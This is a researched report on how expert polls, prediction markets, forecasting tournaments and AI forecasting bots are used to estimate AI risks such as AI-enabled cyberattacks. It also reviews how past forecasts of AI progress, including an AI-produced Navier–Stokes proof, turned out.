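*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that used five puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each puzzle, experts assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would create malware and install it at a large company. Professional forecasters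 had put the chance without AI at 25%.

The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time, which were far weaker than today's, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures come from very few people. Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven finished, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who misunderstood the question. The experts also had only 15 minutes per puzzle.

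The researchers had split the experts into two groups. On the second-hardest puzzle, the three remaining members of the first group answered 40%, 55% and 60% before discussion and 55%, 60% and 60% after it. The two in the second group began at 32% and 35% and both ended at 33%. Answers within each group converged, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. The first group thought that many criminals lacked technical skills, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that tidy puzzles revealed little about messy real attacks. The mean of all five final answers is 48%, which is not close to any expert's answer.

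#### Nine models of cyberattacks

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues), followed in December 2025. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

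A human panel estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each of the model's ten inputs had five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. The experts answered alone, met online for a discussion led by superforecasters, and then answered again.

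The researchers followed Morgan's warning about non-linear models. Their simulation picked one expert at random, ran the whole model with that person's numbers, and repeated this many times. It never combined one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage they do. Each expert was equally likely to be picked, so the study did not weight experts by performance.

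The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers. Morgan's doubts about predicting human behaviour may explain some of this difference, but Murray and colleagues point out that probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far people can disagree. Some individual answers were odd. One expert's estimate of an input with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

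For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds. They compared these simulated experts with the human panel on the ransomware model. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities compounds these gaps. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and dollars of damage were each 70% lower, the estimated total loss would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human figure. The human panel's estimates of the increase in risk were in fact sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

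AI raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models and lowered it in the two covering espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools of the time might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, and removing a long upper tail lowers the mean even if the middle estimate stays the same. The apparent fall in risk may therefore come partly from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

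The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The models are more useful for finding where experts disagree. A regulator who learns that experts disagree mostly about the number of attackers can pay for better data on attackers. A poll that ranked "cyberattacks" third among AI risks would not have shown the need for that data.

### What scoring AI experts would take

Neither SaferAI study could check its experts' main estimates against real outcomes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about such methods, calls this a key unresolved challenge. It also notes that few people understand both AI development and a particular field of risk, and that their time is expensive.

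The classical model can work in AI only if the test questions draw on the same knowledge as the target questions. Cooke and colleagues suggest looking for existing measurements that are still unpublished. For cyber risk, organisers could ask how many ransomware attacks the police will record next quarter, or how much an AI model helped novice hackers in a trial whose results are still private. Such questions test whether an expert can connect an AI model's abilities with events outside the laboratory, while trivia about past models would mostly test memory.

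No question with a known answer closely resembles the question of whether AI systems will escape human control, and experts who are good at short-range AI forecasts may not be good at answering it. For such risks, weighting experts by performance could make a combined estimate look more scientific without making it more accurate. It would be more honest to weight experts equally and list all their answers and reasons.

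Experts must also agree to take the test. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, William Sutherland and Mark Burgman argue that policymakers treat expert estimates as data and should test them as rigorously as other data. Senior experts may not welcome this, since most of Cooke's experts did badly. But 530 experts did take part, and organisers can make participation easier by publishing scores without names.

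Ten test questions would add perhaps an hour to each expert's work, though writing good ones takes the organisers much longer. That effort is hard to justify for a quick vote on priorities, but it is little work for a panel whose estimate could affect how hundreds of millions of dollars are spent. Even if the organisers then weighted the experts equally, they would know whether the panel's ranges were far too narrow.

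## Comparing polls with prediction markets and forecasting tournaments

Cooke's method tests experts on side questions before anyone relies on their answers to the main ones. Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments let people revise their forecasts until events settle the question, then score those forecasts. Both have often been more accurate than ordinary polls. But poll organisers can copy much of what makes them accurate without setting up a market, so officials need to know which features matter.

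### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if Congress passes a law to license AI developers by the end of next year, and nothing if it doesn't. The contract trades at 40 cents. Nadia puts the chance at 55%, so she expects to make 15 cents on each contract she buys. If the law passes, she gains 60 cents per contract, and if it doesn't, she loses 40. She can also sell early for a profit of 20 cents if a committee approves the bill and the price rises to 60 cents. Buyers like Nadia push the price up and sellers push it down. Observers read a price of 40 cents as a probability of 40%.

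That reading assumes that traders care only about expected profit, pay no fees and don't mind waiting for their money. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues explain in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (2019) that the price is the point at which optimists' and pessimists' orders meet, not an average of everyone's opinion, so people who trade heavily have more influence. In the market they studied, ten of the 535 traders placed 44% of the orders by volume. This helps accuracy if the heavy traders have done well by being right.

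In a forecasting tournament, people state their probabilities directly and compete for a good score instead of a profit. Scores are easiest to interpret when they compare forecasters on the same questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander notes that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Metaculus therefore scores people against each other. If you gave probability *p* to what actually happened and a rival gave it *r*, your score against that rival is 100 × ln(*p* ÷ *r*). For example, if you say an event is 80% likely and your rival says 50%, you gain 47 points if it happens and lose 92 if it doesn't. As with the Brier score, you can expect to do best by reporting what you believe.

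Some markets pay out by the same rule as the tournament. When few people are trading, Nadia may find nobody to sell to her. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this with a program that always offers to trade and raises the price a little with each purchase. On one setting, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% pays $92 for contracts that return $139 if the event happens, so the trader gains $47 or loses $92, as in the tournament. On that setting, if the price starts at 50%, the market's sponsor can lose at most $69.

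Prediction markets and forecasting tournaments both give people a reason to be accurate and leave a public record of who was. Participants can also update their forecasts as news arrives. A survey completed in March can't reflect a committee vote in April, but traders could move the price of Nadia's contract within minutes of the vote.

### Election markets and opinion polls

The longest-running comparison comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988. In its vote-share markets, a contract pays 44 cents if a candidate wins 44% of the vote, so the price is a forecast of that share. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, compared these prices with 964 national polls from five US presidential elections and found that the price was closer to the result 74% of the time. Traders could invest no more than $500 each,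 and they were far from representative of voters. Three-quarters were men, and in 2000 a fifth lived in Iowa.

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, objected that comparing raw polls with market prices was unfair. A poll records how people would vote today, while a price forecasts the result on election day. Early leads usually shrink, so a president who is ahead by 60 to 40 in May will probably win by less, and sensible traders allow for that. Erikson and Wlezien adjusted the polls in the same way. For each of the 200 days before an election, they used earlier elections, going back to 1952, to estimate how a lead on that day had translated into votes.

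The uncorrected polls missed the result by 4.46 percentage points on average, compared with 2.41 for the market. The corrected polls were more accurate than the market in three of the five elections, and they gave better probabilities of victory in all four elections for which Iowa ran a market on the winner.

Later elections didn't settle the matter. *Prediction markets vs polls*, a study of the 2008 and 2012 elections, found that the market beat the polls and that correcting the polls made them, if anything, less accurate. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, corrected both polls and market prices from 2008 for their known biases, and found that the market was better early in the campaign and in uncertain races. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, found that betting markets predicted far better before opinion polls existed than afterwards.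 Traders can evidently gather information without polls, but may add little when polls are available.

These results apply only partly to expert polls. Erikson and Wlezien could correct the polls because they had decades of elections to learn from. Berg and colleagues used uncorrected polls partly because many forecasting problems have no such history. AI governance doesn't have one either. But expert polls usually ask for forecasts, so they don't share the main handicap of voter polls.

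### How much of the advantage comes from trading

Better evidence comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project won it. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the project's success to training forecasters, rewarding careful thought through teams and markets, grouping the best forecasters together as superforecasters, and using better algorithms to combine forecasts. The project had thousands of volunteers and could assign them to different methods at random, which is impossible when comparing voters with traders.

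Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, assigned more than 2,400 people either to a market or to a "prediction poll", where they gave probabilities and received Brier scores. Over two seasons and 261 events, the market was more accurate than the simple average of the poll. But the poll was more accurate when its participants worked in teams and an algorithm favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and adjusted the result for calibration. The teams' lead was largest in the early stages of long questions. The analysis left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so they don't explain the teams' lead. Some of that lead may come from extra effort, because people in the market were less active than people in teams, as the blog Bayesian Investor notes.

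Dana and colleagues required the 535 people in their market to state their own probability before placing each order. This gave them both a price and a set of stated beliefs from the same people on 113 questions. The table shows how accuracy changed as they improved the way they combined those beliefs. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures to match the scale used so far.

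| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent fifth of the beliefs only | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight for people with good records | 0.109 |
| The same, pushed towards 0% or 100% | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the price and the fully adjusted beliefs | 0.105 |

Dropping stale answers closed about 60% of the gap between the simple average and the market. Weighting people by their records closed the rest and put the average slightly ahead of the market price. That lead was too small to rule out chance, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. On these figures, the market's whole advantage came from combining beliefs well.

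The experiment doesn't show that a poll can work without a market, because participants could see the current price when they stated their beliefs. Atanasov's team compared separate groups, so its result, which also favours well-run polls, is stronger evidence on that point. An organiser also needs track records to weight participants by, which a one-off poll doesn't have.

The last adjustment deserves caution. Each person knows only part of the evidence and hedges, so the average of many people's forecasts tends to be too close to 50%. Dana and colleagues replaced the average *p* with *p*² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which turns 70% into 84%. They could show that the exponent of 2 worked because they had earlier questions with known outcomes. The same formula would turn a panel's 10% chance of an AI catastrophe into 1.2%, but nobody has the outcomes needed to check whether 1.2% is more accurate.

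#### Choosing the best people

Atanasov and three colleagues later examined 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions from the same tournament. Hanson, who was on a rival team, summarises the results in *Elite-Only Financial Markets* on Overcoming Bias. A market with Hanson's automated trader was about as accurate as a poll combined by a complex algorithm. Selecting the most accurate 2% of people in one year and using only them in later years improved accuracy by roughly 14–18%, whether the market or the poll had identified them. Choosing skilled people therefore mattered more than choosing between those two methods.

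Hanson accepts this for a manager who trusts whoever selects the elite, but worries that in public institutions, interest groups would press to have their own people certified. A ministry could limit that danger by publishing the selection rule and basing it only on past scores. Mellers and Tetlock also have a stake in the answer, because they founded a company that sells forecasts of this kind.

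Claims about elite forecasters need the same scrutiny as claims about markets. Penn Today reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%. According to the Institute for Progress's *Can policymakers trust forecasters*, a fair comparison gave these amateurs a 10% advantage, which was not statistically significant. Part of the 30% advantage probably came from a better method of combining forecasts.

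#### Two tests outside politics

Researchers have also used markets to predict which scientific findings will hold up when another team repeats the experiment. In markets on 41 psychology studies, reported by Anna Dreber and colleagues in 2015, prices pointed to the right result for 29 (71%), while a survey of the traders beforehand was right about 58% of the time. In a later analysis of 103 findings from four such projects, the markets were right on about 73%, and the surveys did almost as well. Predicting replications is closer to expert polling on AI than predicting elections is, since specialists were judging work in their own field. But as with elections, there was a clear result to check the predictions against, in this case within a few years.

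In a 2011 laboratory experiment, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong divided 227 people among four methods for answering ten factual questions with percentages as answers: ordinary meetings, meetings in which people first wrote down their own estimates, Delphi groups and prediction markets. Overall, the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Delphi beat ordinary meetings on two questions and matched them on the rest, while markets did worse than ordinary meetings on three questions and better on none. Participants also found the market the hardest method to use. However, no one had special knowledge, so the experiment didn't test what markets are supposed to do best, which is to combine scattered information.

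### Why governance questions are harder

The questions in these studies mostly settled within months. Over longer periods, traders have little reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster within ten years trades at 10 cents, and a well-informed trader is sure the true chance is 2%. The trader can bet against the disaster by paying 90 cents for a contract that will be worth 98 cents on average in ten years. That returns less than 0.9% a year, worse than most savings accounts, so the price can stay five times too high. Paying interest on the stakes would help. The problem already appears in questions lasting a few months. In the first half of each question's life, Dana and colleagues' adjusted beliefs were more accurate than prices, scoring 0.116 against 0.136 (lower is better), while in the second half prices were slightly ahead.

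Prediction markets can't measure the probability of some outcomes. Nobody could collect on a bet that AI will wipe out humanity, so the price could be near zero even if the risk were high. Bets on other outcomes need a referee to settle them. Traders betting on "AI has seriously weakened democracy by 2035" would have to predict the referee's decision, and might focus more on the referee's politics than on the state of democracy.

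Many policy questions would also attract very few traders. Dana and colleagues found that prices did worse relative to stated beliefs when the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell was wide. An automated trader keeps such a market open, but someone has to fund it, and it can't bring in informed people.

Thin markets are also cheaper to manipulate, though the evidence from busier ones is reassuring. Iowa Now's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* reports that two researchers tried and failed to manipulate Iowa's 2000 presidential market, although such attempts can move prices briefly. In laboratory experiments by Hanson and colleagues, manipulators offered other traders an easy profit, and the price stayed accurate. But the sums in Iowa were small, with only $46,237 traded in the whole 2004 vote-share market. A company that stood to lose $50 million from a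 regulation could afford to lose far more than $46,237 pushing a price if it knew that officials would act on it. An official should ask how much money it would take to move the price by ten points and keep it there for a week.

Inside information is a harder problem because it makes prices more accurate. An employee who knows that a model failed a safety test could profit by trading on it, and others would learn of the failure from the price. But the employee would also have a reason to hide the failure until the trade was complete. Worse, someone able to cause an incident could bet on it first. A private poll of staff, with legal protection for those who answer, might gather the same information with less harm.

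#### "If" and "because"

Officials often want to know what a policy would change, but conditional markets like those in Hanson's futarchy can give a misleading answer. These markets cancel all bets if their condition isn't met. One could estimate the chance of a serious AI incident if the licensing law passes, and another the chance if it fails. But a law may pass because the danger has grown, in which case the difference between the two estimates would partly reflect that danger and not just the law's effect.

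Suppose the next generation of AI models is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly harmless, and that legislators, but not traders, will find out which before they vote.

| Next generation | Chance that the law passes | Chance of an incident with the law | Chance of an incident without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Fairly harmless | 20% | 2% | 4% |

The law reduces the risk whether the models are dangerous or harmless. Averaged over the two cases, it cuts the chance of an incident from 17% to 11%. But if the law passes, there is an 80% chance that the models are dangerous, so the price in the market conditional on its passing should be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. If the law fails, there is an 80% chance that the models are harmless, so the price in the other market should be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2%. An official who only compared the prices would think that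 the law nearly doubled the risk.

Every trader in this example is well calibrated, so better forecasters wouldn't solve the problem. It would largely disappear if traders learned, before the vote, what the legislators know. If the models proved dangerous, for example, the two prices would move to 20% and 30%, and the comparison would be correct.

Another remedy is to decide some cases by lottery and cancel the bets on all the others. The prices would then be 11% and 17%, which are correct. But if only one case in twenty went to the lottery, traders would get their money back 95% of the time and have little reason to study the question. A legislature is also unlikely to decide a licensing law by lottery, though a regulator could more easily use one to choose which companies it inspects first.

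Expert polls can have the same problem. An expert who is asked "How likely is an incident if the law passes?" may reasonably take the law's passage as a sign of danger. Poll organisers can at least ask directly how much the law would change the risk if everything else stayed the same, whereas a market needs an event that settles the question.

### Predicting another group's answer

In 2021, Ezra Karger, Tetlock and two colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that no event will settle soon. Two groups work separately on the same question, and each person earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. Because the groups can't coordinate, the natural way to predict a careful group's answer is to work out the answer carefully. On questions that did have outcomes, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes. The researchers also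 had two teams of superforecasters estimate how many lives various Covid-19 policies would save, a kind of causal question that conditional markets can't answer. FRI later used reciprocal scoring in its tournament on existential risk.

The method rewards people for predicting informed opinion, so it is only as accurate as that opinion. Suppose one expert has found a flaw in a widely used safety technique and now puts the chance of a disaster at 40%, but knows that the other group hasn't heard about the flaw and will say 5%. The expert earns the most by also saying 5%, so the official never learns the panel's most valuable estimate.

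Organisers can limit the damage by asking each person for their own probability as well as their prediction of the other group's median, and by inviting reasons when the two are far apart. They can also add a few questions whose answers will be known within a year. The results show whether the panel has any skill, though they don't prove that it will judge the distant question well.

### What AI forecasters change

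Until 2025, an organiser who wanted the most accurate short-range forecasts would have chosen a team of skilled people. Evidence from 2026 makes that choice much less obvious.

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots", on the same live questions. On the logarithmic score described above, the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the right answer a 49% probability when the professionals gave it 60%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had fallen to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and to 0.26 by summer, which is like 59.8% against 60%.

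The summer result was a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the teams are equally good. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the professionals' true lead could be as large as the difference between 60% and 56%, or the bots could be ahead by a similar amount. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions in the spring comparison, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

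The choice of bots mattered a lot. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12 points, so an official can't expect a forecast as good as a professional's from just any AI model. Adding more bots doesn't guarantee more independent evidence, since many run on the same few models and may make the same errors.

AI systems have also done well in other forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year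 earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems went on to finish first and second in the Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. FRI acknowledges that the statistical adjustment it uses to compare those scores with current ones becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus professionals' large lead over the bots, but the 2026 results have made that argument outdated.

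The most important objection to AI systems' results on ForecastBench is that the benchmark shows them the current price on questions taken from prediction platforms. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark, compared 527 forecasters with the price they were shown. Of these, 442 did worse than if they had copied it, and none demonstrably beat it. The AI systems' success on these questions is therefore partly due to the accuracy of the crowds they could copy. An official should check for an active market or forecasting platform before paying for a new forecast of any kind.

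Market prices can still be wrong. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. In its example, from September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. That single case is weak evidence, because if the true chance was 92%, a forecast of 100% would still have looked better than the market 92% of the time.

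A human panel is no longer the obvious default for a question that will settle within months and has plenty of public information available. It would be more sensible to start with a few forecasting bots that have good records on live questions, compare their forecasts with any active market, and bring in experts when the forecasts disagree or the experts know something that isn't public. People still need to decide which outcomes matter and whether a question captures them. For risks decades away, there is no comparable evidence that bots forecast better than experts, or that either group forecasts well.

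Organisers can also run polls and forecasts side by side. Bright Line Watch is a group of political scientists who survey experts on American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from three AI forecasting companies beside the experts' medians and includes the AI systems' reasoning. A survey on AI risk could do the same at little cost. If the experts said 30% and the AI systems said 5%, an official could look for the fact or assumption behind the gap before deciding which number to use.

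## How expert forecasts about AI have turned out

Most evidence on forecasting methods comes from elections, wars and psychology experiments, but enough forecasting questions about AI have now been resolved to provide a smaller record. These questions cover benchmark scores, company revenues, famous mathematical problems and a few thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts on 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected much less AI progress than occurred.

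| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

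The four outcomes are closer to one surprise than to four, because general progress in language models drove them all. If they had been independent, the experts' figures would give a 0.2% chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' figures about 0.003%.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters made larger errors on AI, so they must have forecast other topics better, apparently including climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts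 of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

AI experts and climate experts both expected more from their field's technology than superforecasters did. That made the AI experts more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate experts less accurate. The AI experts may therefore have done better as much because of optimism about their field as because of knowledge of it.

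Taking the median of everyone's forecasts required almost no work and improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. The median did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change rule.

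According to FRI, the simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. That is a poor reason to trust a no-change rule about disasters. As Narayanan and Kapoor's example showed, accuracy scores barely distinguish people who judge rare events well from people who don't.

FRI also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-run questions held different views about risks to humanity by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Luck affects anyone's score on 38 questions, which would make a real relationship harder to detect, and skill at predicting hydrogen prices may have little to do with judgement about AI. Still, these results give no reason to dismiss either the worried or the unworried as bad forecasters.

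### The LEAP panel

LEAP, FRI's monthly panel, can survey the same people repeatedly as AI changes. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, panellists give a middle estimate, a low one that they think the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also explain their reasoning. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

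Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed as groups, but individuals did not. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. A LEAP median reported alone therefore omits both how much experts disagreed and how uncertain each one was.

Most LEAP questions resolve in 2027, 2030 or 2040, but a few forecasts have already failed. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment on that report, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier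 models had already solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but calling the result "five years early" exaggerates the surprise, because each problem is worth almost seven percentage points.

In spring 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then estimates the longest task an AI model can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That result was already above the public's year-end forecast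 and 0.3 hours below the experts'.

Respondents to the same survey also forecast when the measure would reach eight hours, which is about 1.4 doublings from the Mythos value. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. These dates will be a better test of LEAP than the year-end forecast because they depend on a trend rather than the release of one model.

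The panel has changed its broader views only a little. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the average rating among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem

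In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 it had awarded a prize for only one. Several groups of forecasters then estimated when AI would solve another, which makes it possible to compare their methods.

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts gave median probabilities of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of them put the 2030 figure at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that he expected to solve one of the problems within about a year and a half. Sceptics thought the problems needed new concepts that current AI could not invent. Many also cited Clay's rule that a solution must have been published for at least two years before the institute will consider it.

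In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI could solve long-standing problems of this kind. The combined forecast was a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. The question covered only feasibility, meaning that a leading laboratory could build such a system in less than a year if it chose to.

Online forecasters faced stricter questions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Also on Metaculus, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) leaves the date open. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* allow people to build and prompt the AI but not to add any mathematical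 ideas. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* lists a contract that pays out on Clay's next award, whether a person or an AI solves the problem.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Anthropic's Claude, and volunteers who maintain the proof-checking software verified it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, still listed both problems as "active" on 23 November, according to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems,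 but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that no one had claimed the prizes by early December.

The last column of the table applies each question's terms to the Navier–Stokes proof. It doesn't record rulings by the organisers. All the forecasts predate the proof except Solflare's, which are undated.

| Source | Forecast | What has to happen | Does the proof count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 50% by about 2050 | A leading lab could build an AI that solves such a problem | Yes |
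| LEAP experts | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Clay credibly reports a solution by AI, or by people with substantial AI help | Depends on what counts as a report from Clay |
| isinlor | 38% | AI solves the next problem to fall | Depends on how much human help is allowed |
| Metaculus | 26.5% before 2030, median date December 2035 | AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Only with journal publication, and if the AI was independent |
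| Manifold | 31% before 2030, 50% before 2035 | AI produces the whole argument, and a journal publishes it or Clay accepts it | Only with publication or acceptance, and if people added no ideas |
| Solflare | 3% before 2027, 38% before 2030, 58% before 2035 | Clay announces an award | Not until Clay makes an award |

#### The effect of the small print

Under the two-year rule, Clay can't consider the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028, but it said on 11 September 2026 that the problem was "apparently" settled. LEAP's 2027 question should resolve as "yes" if that statement counts as a credible report and a panel of mathematicians agrees that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. It should resolve as "no" if the question requires Clay's formal acceptance, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

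Dan Mayland's forecast shows how much depends on that ruling. Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP research, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that the two-year rule almost ruled out 2027. The 2% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0004 if the answer is "no" and 0.96 if it is "yes". That forecast was mainly about Clay's procedures, so an official who read it as a forecast of AI's mathematical ability would have been badly misled.

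The role of people in the proof is also in dispute. Daily Baltic reports that mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes a complaint by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Alpöge. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started after hearing about their work. OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data. The dispute matters little for LEAP's question, which allows human help, but it could determine how Manifold's question resolves.

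Even Solflare's simple-looking contract is ambiguous. It excludes disproofs and counterexamples, and OpenAI's proof shows that the equations can break down. But Clay's official problem statement accepts a proof of breakdown as a solution, so traders could argue over which wording takes priority.

#### Why one event can't rank the methods

Metaculus stood at 38% on isinlor's question, and LEAP's 2030 median was 20%. These forecasts can't establish that Metaculus beat LEAP, because isinlor's question has no 2030 deadline for the solution. Even if the questions were identical and both resolved as "yes", the result would be only weak evidence for Metaculus. The event would be 1.9 times as likely on the higher forecast as on the lower one, so someone who began with no preference between the methods should end up about 66% confident in the one that said 38%.

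How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is checked. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked Metaculus forecasters whether this would happen by July 2025, and the community gave it a 1% chance. No AI met the deadline, so anyone checking then would have concluded that caution was wise, but AI solved Navier–Stokes 14 months later.

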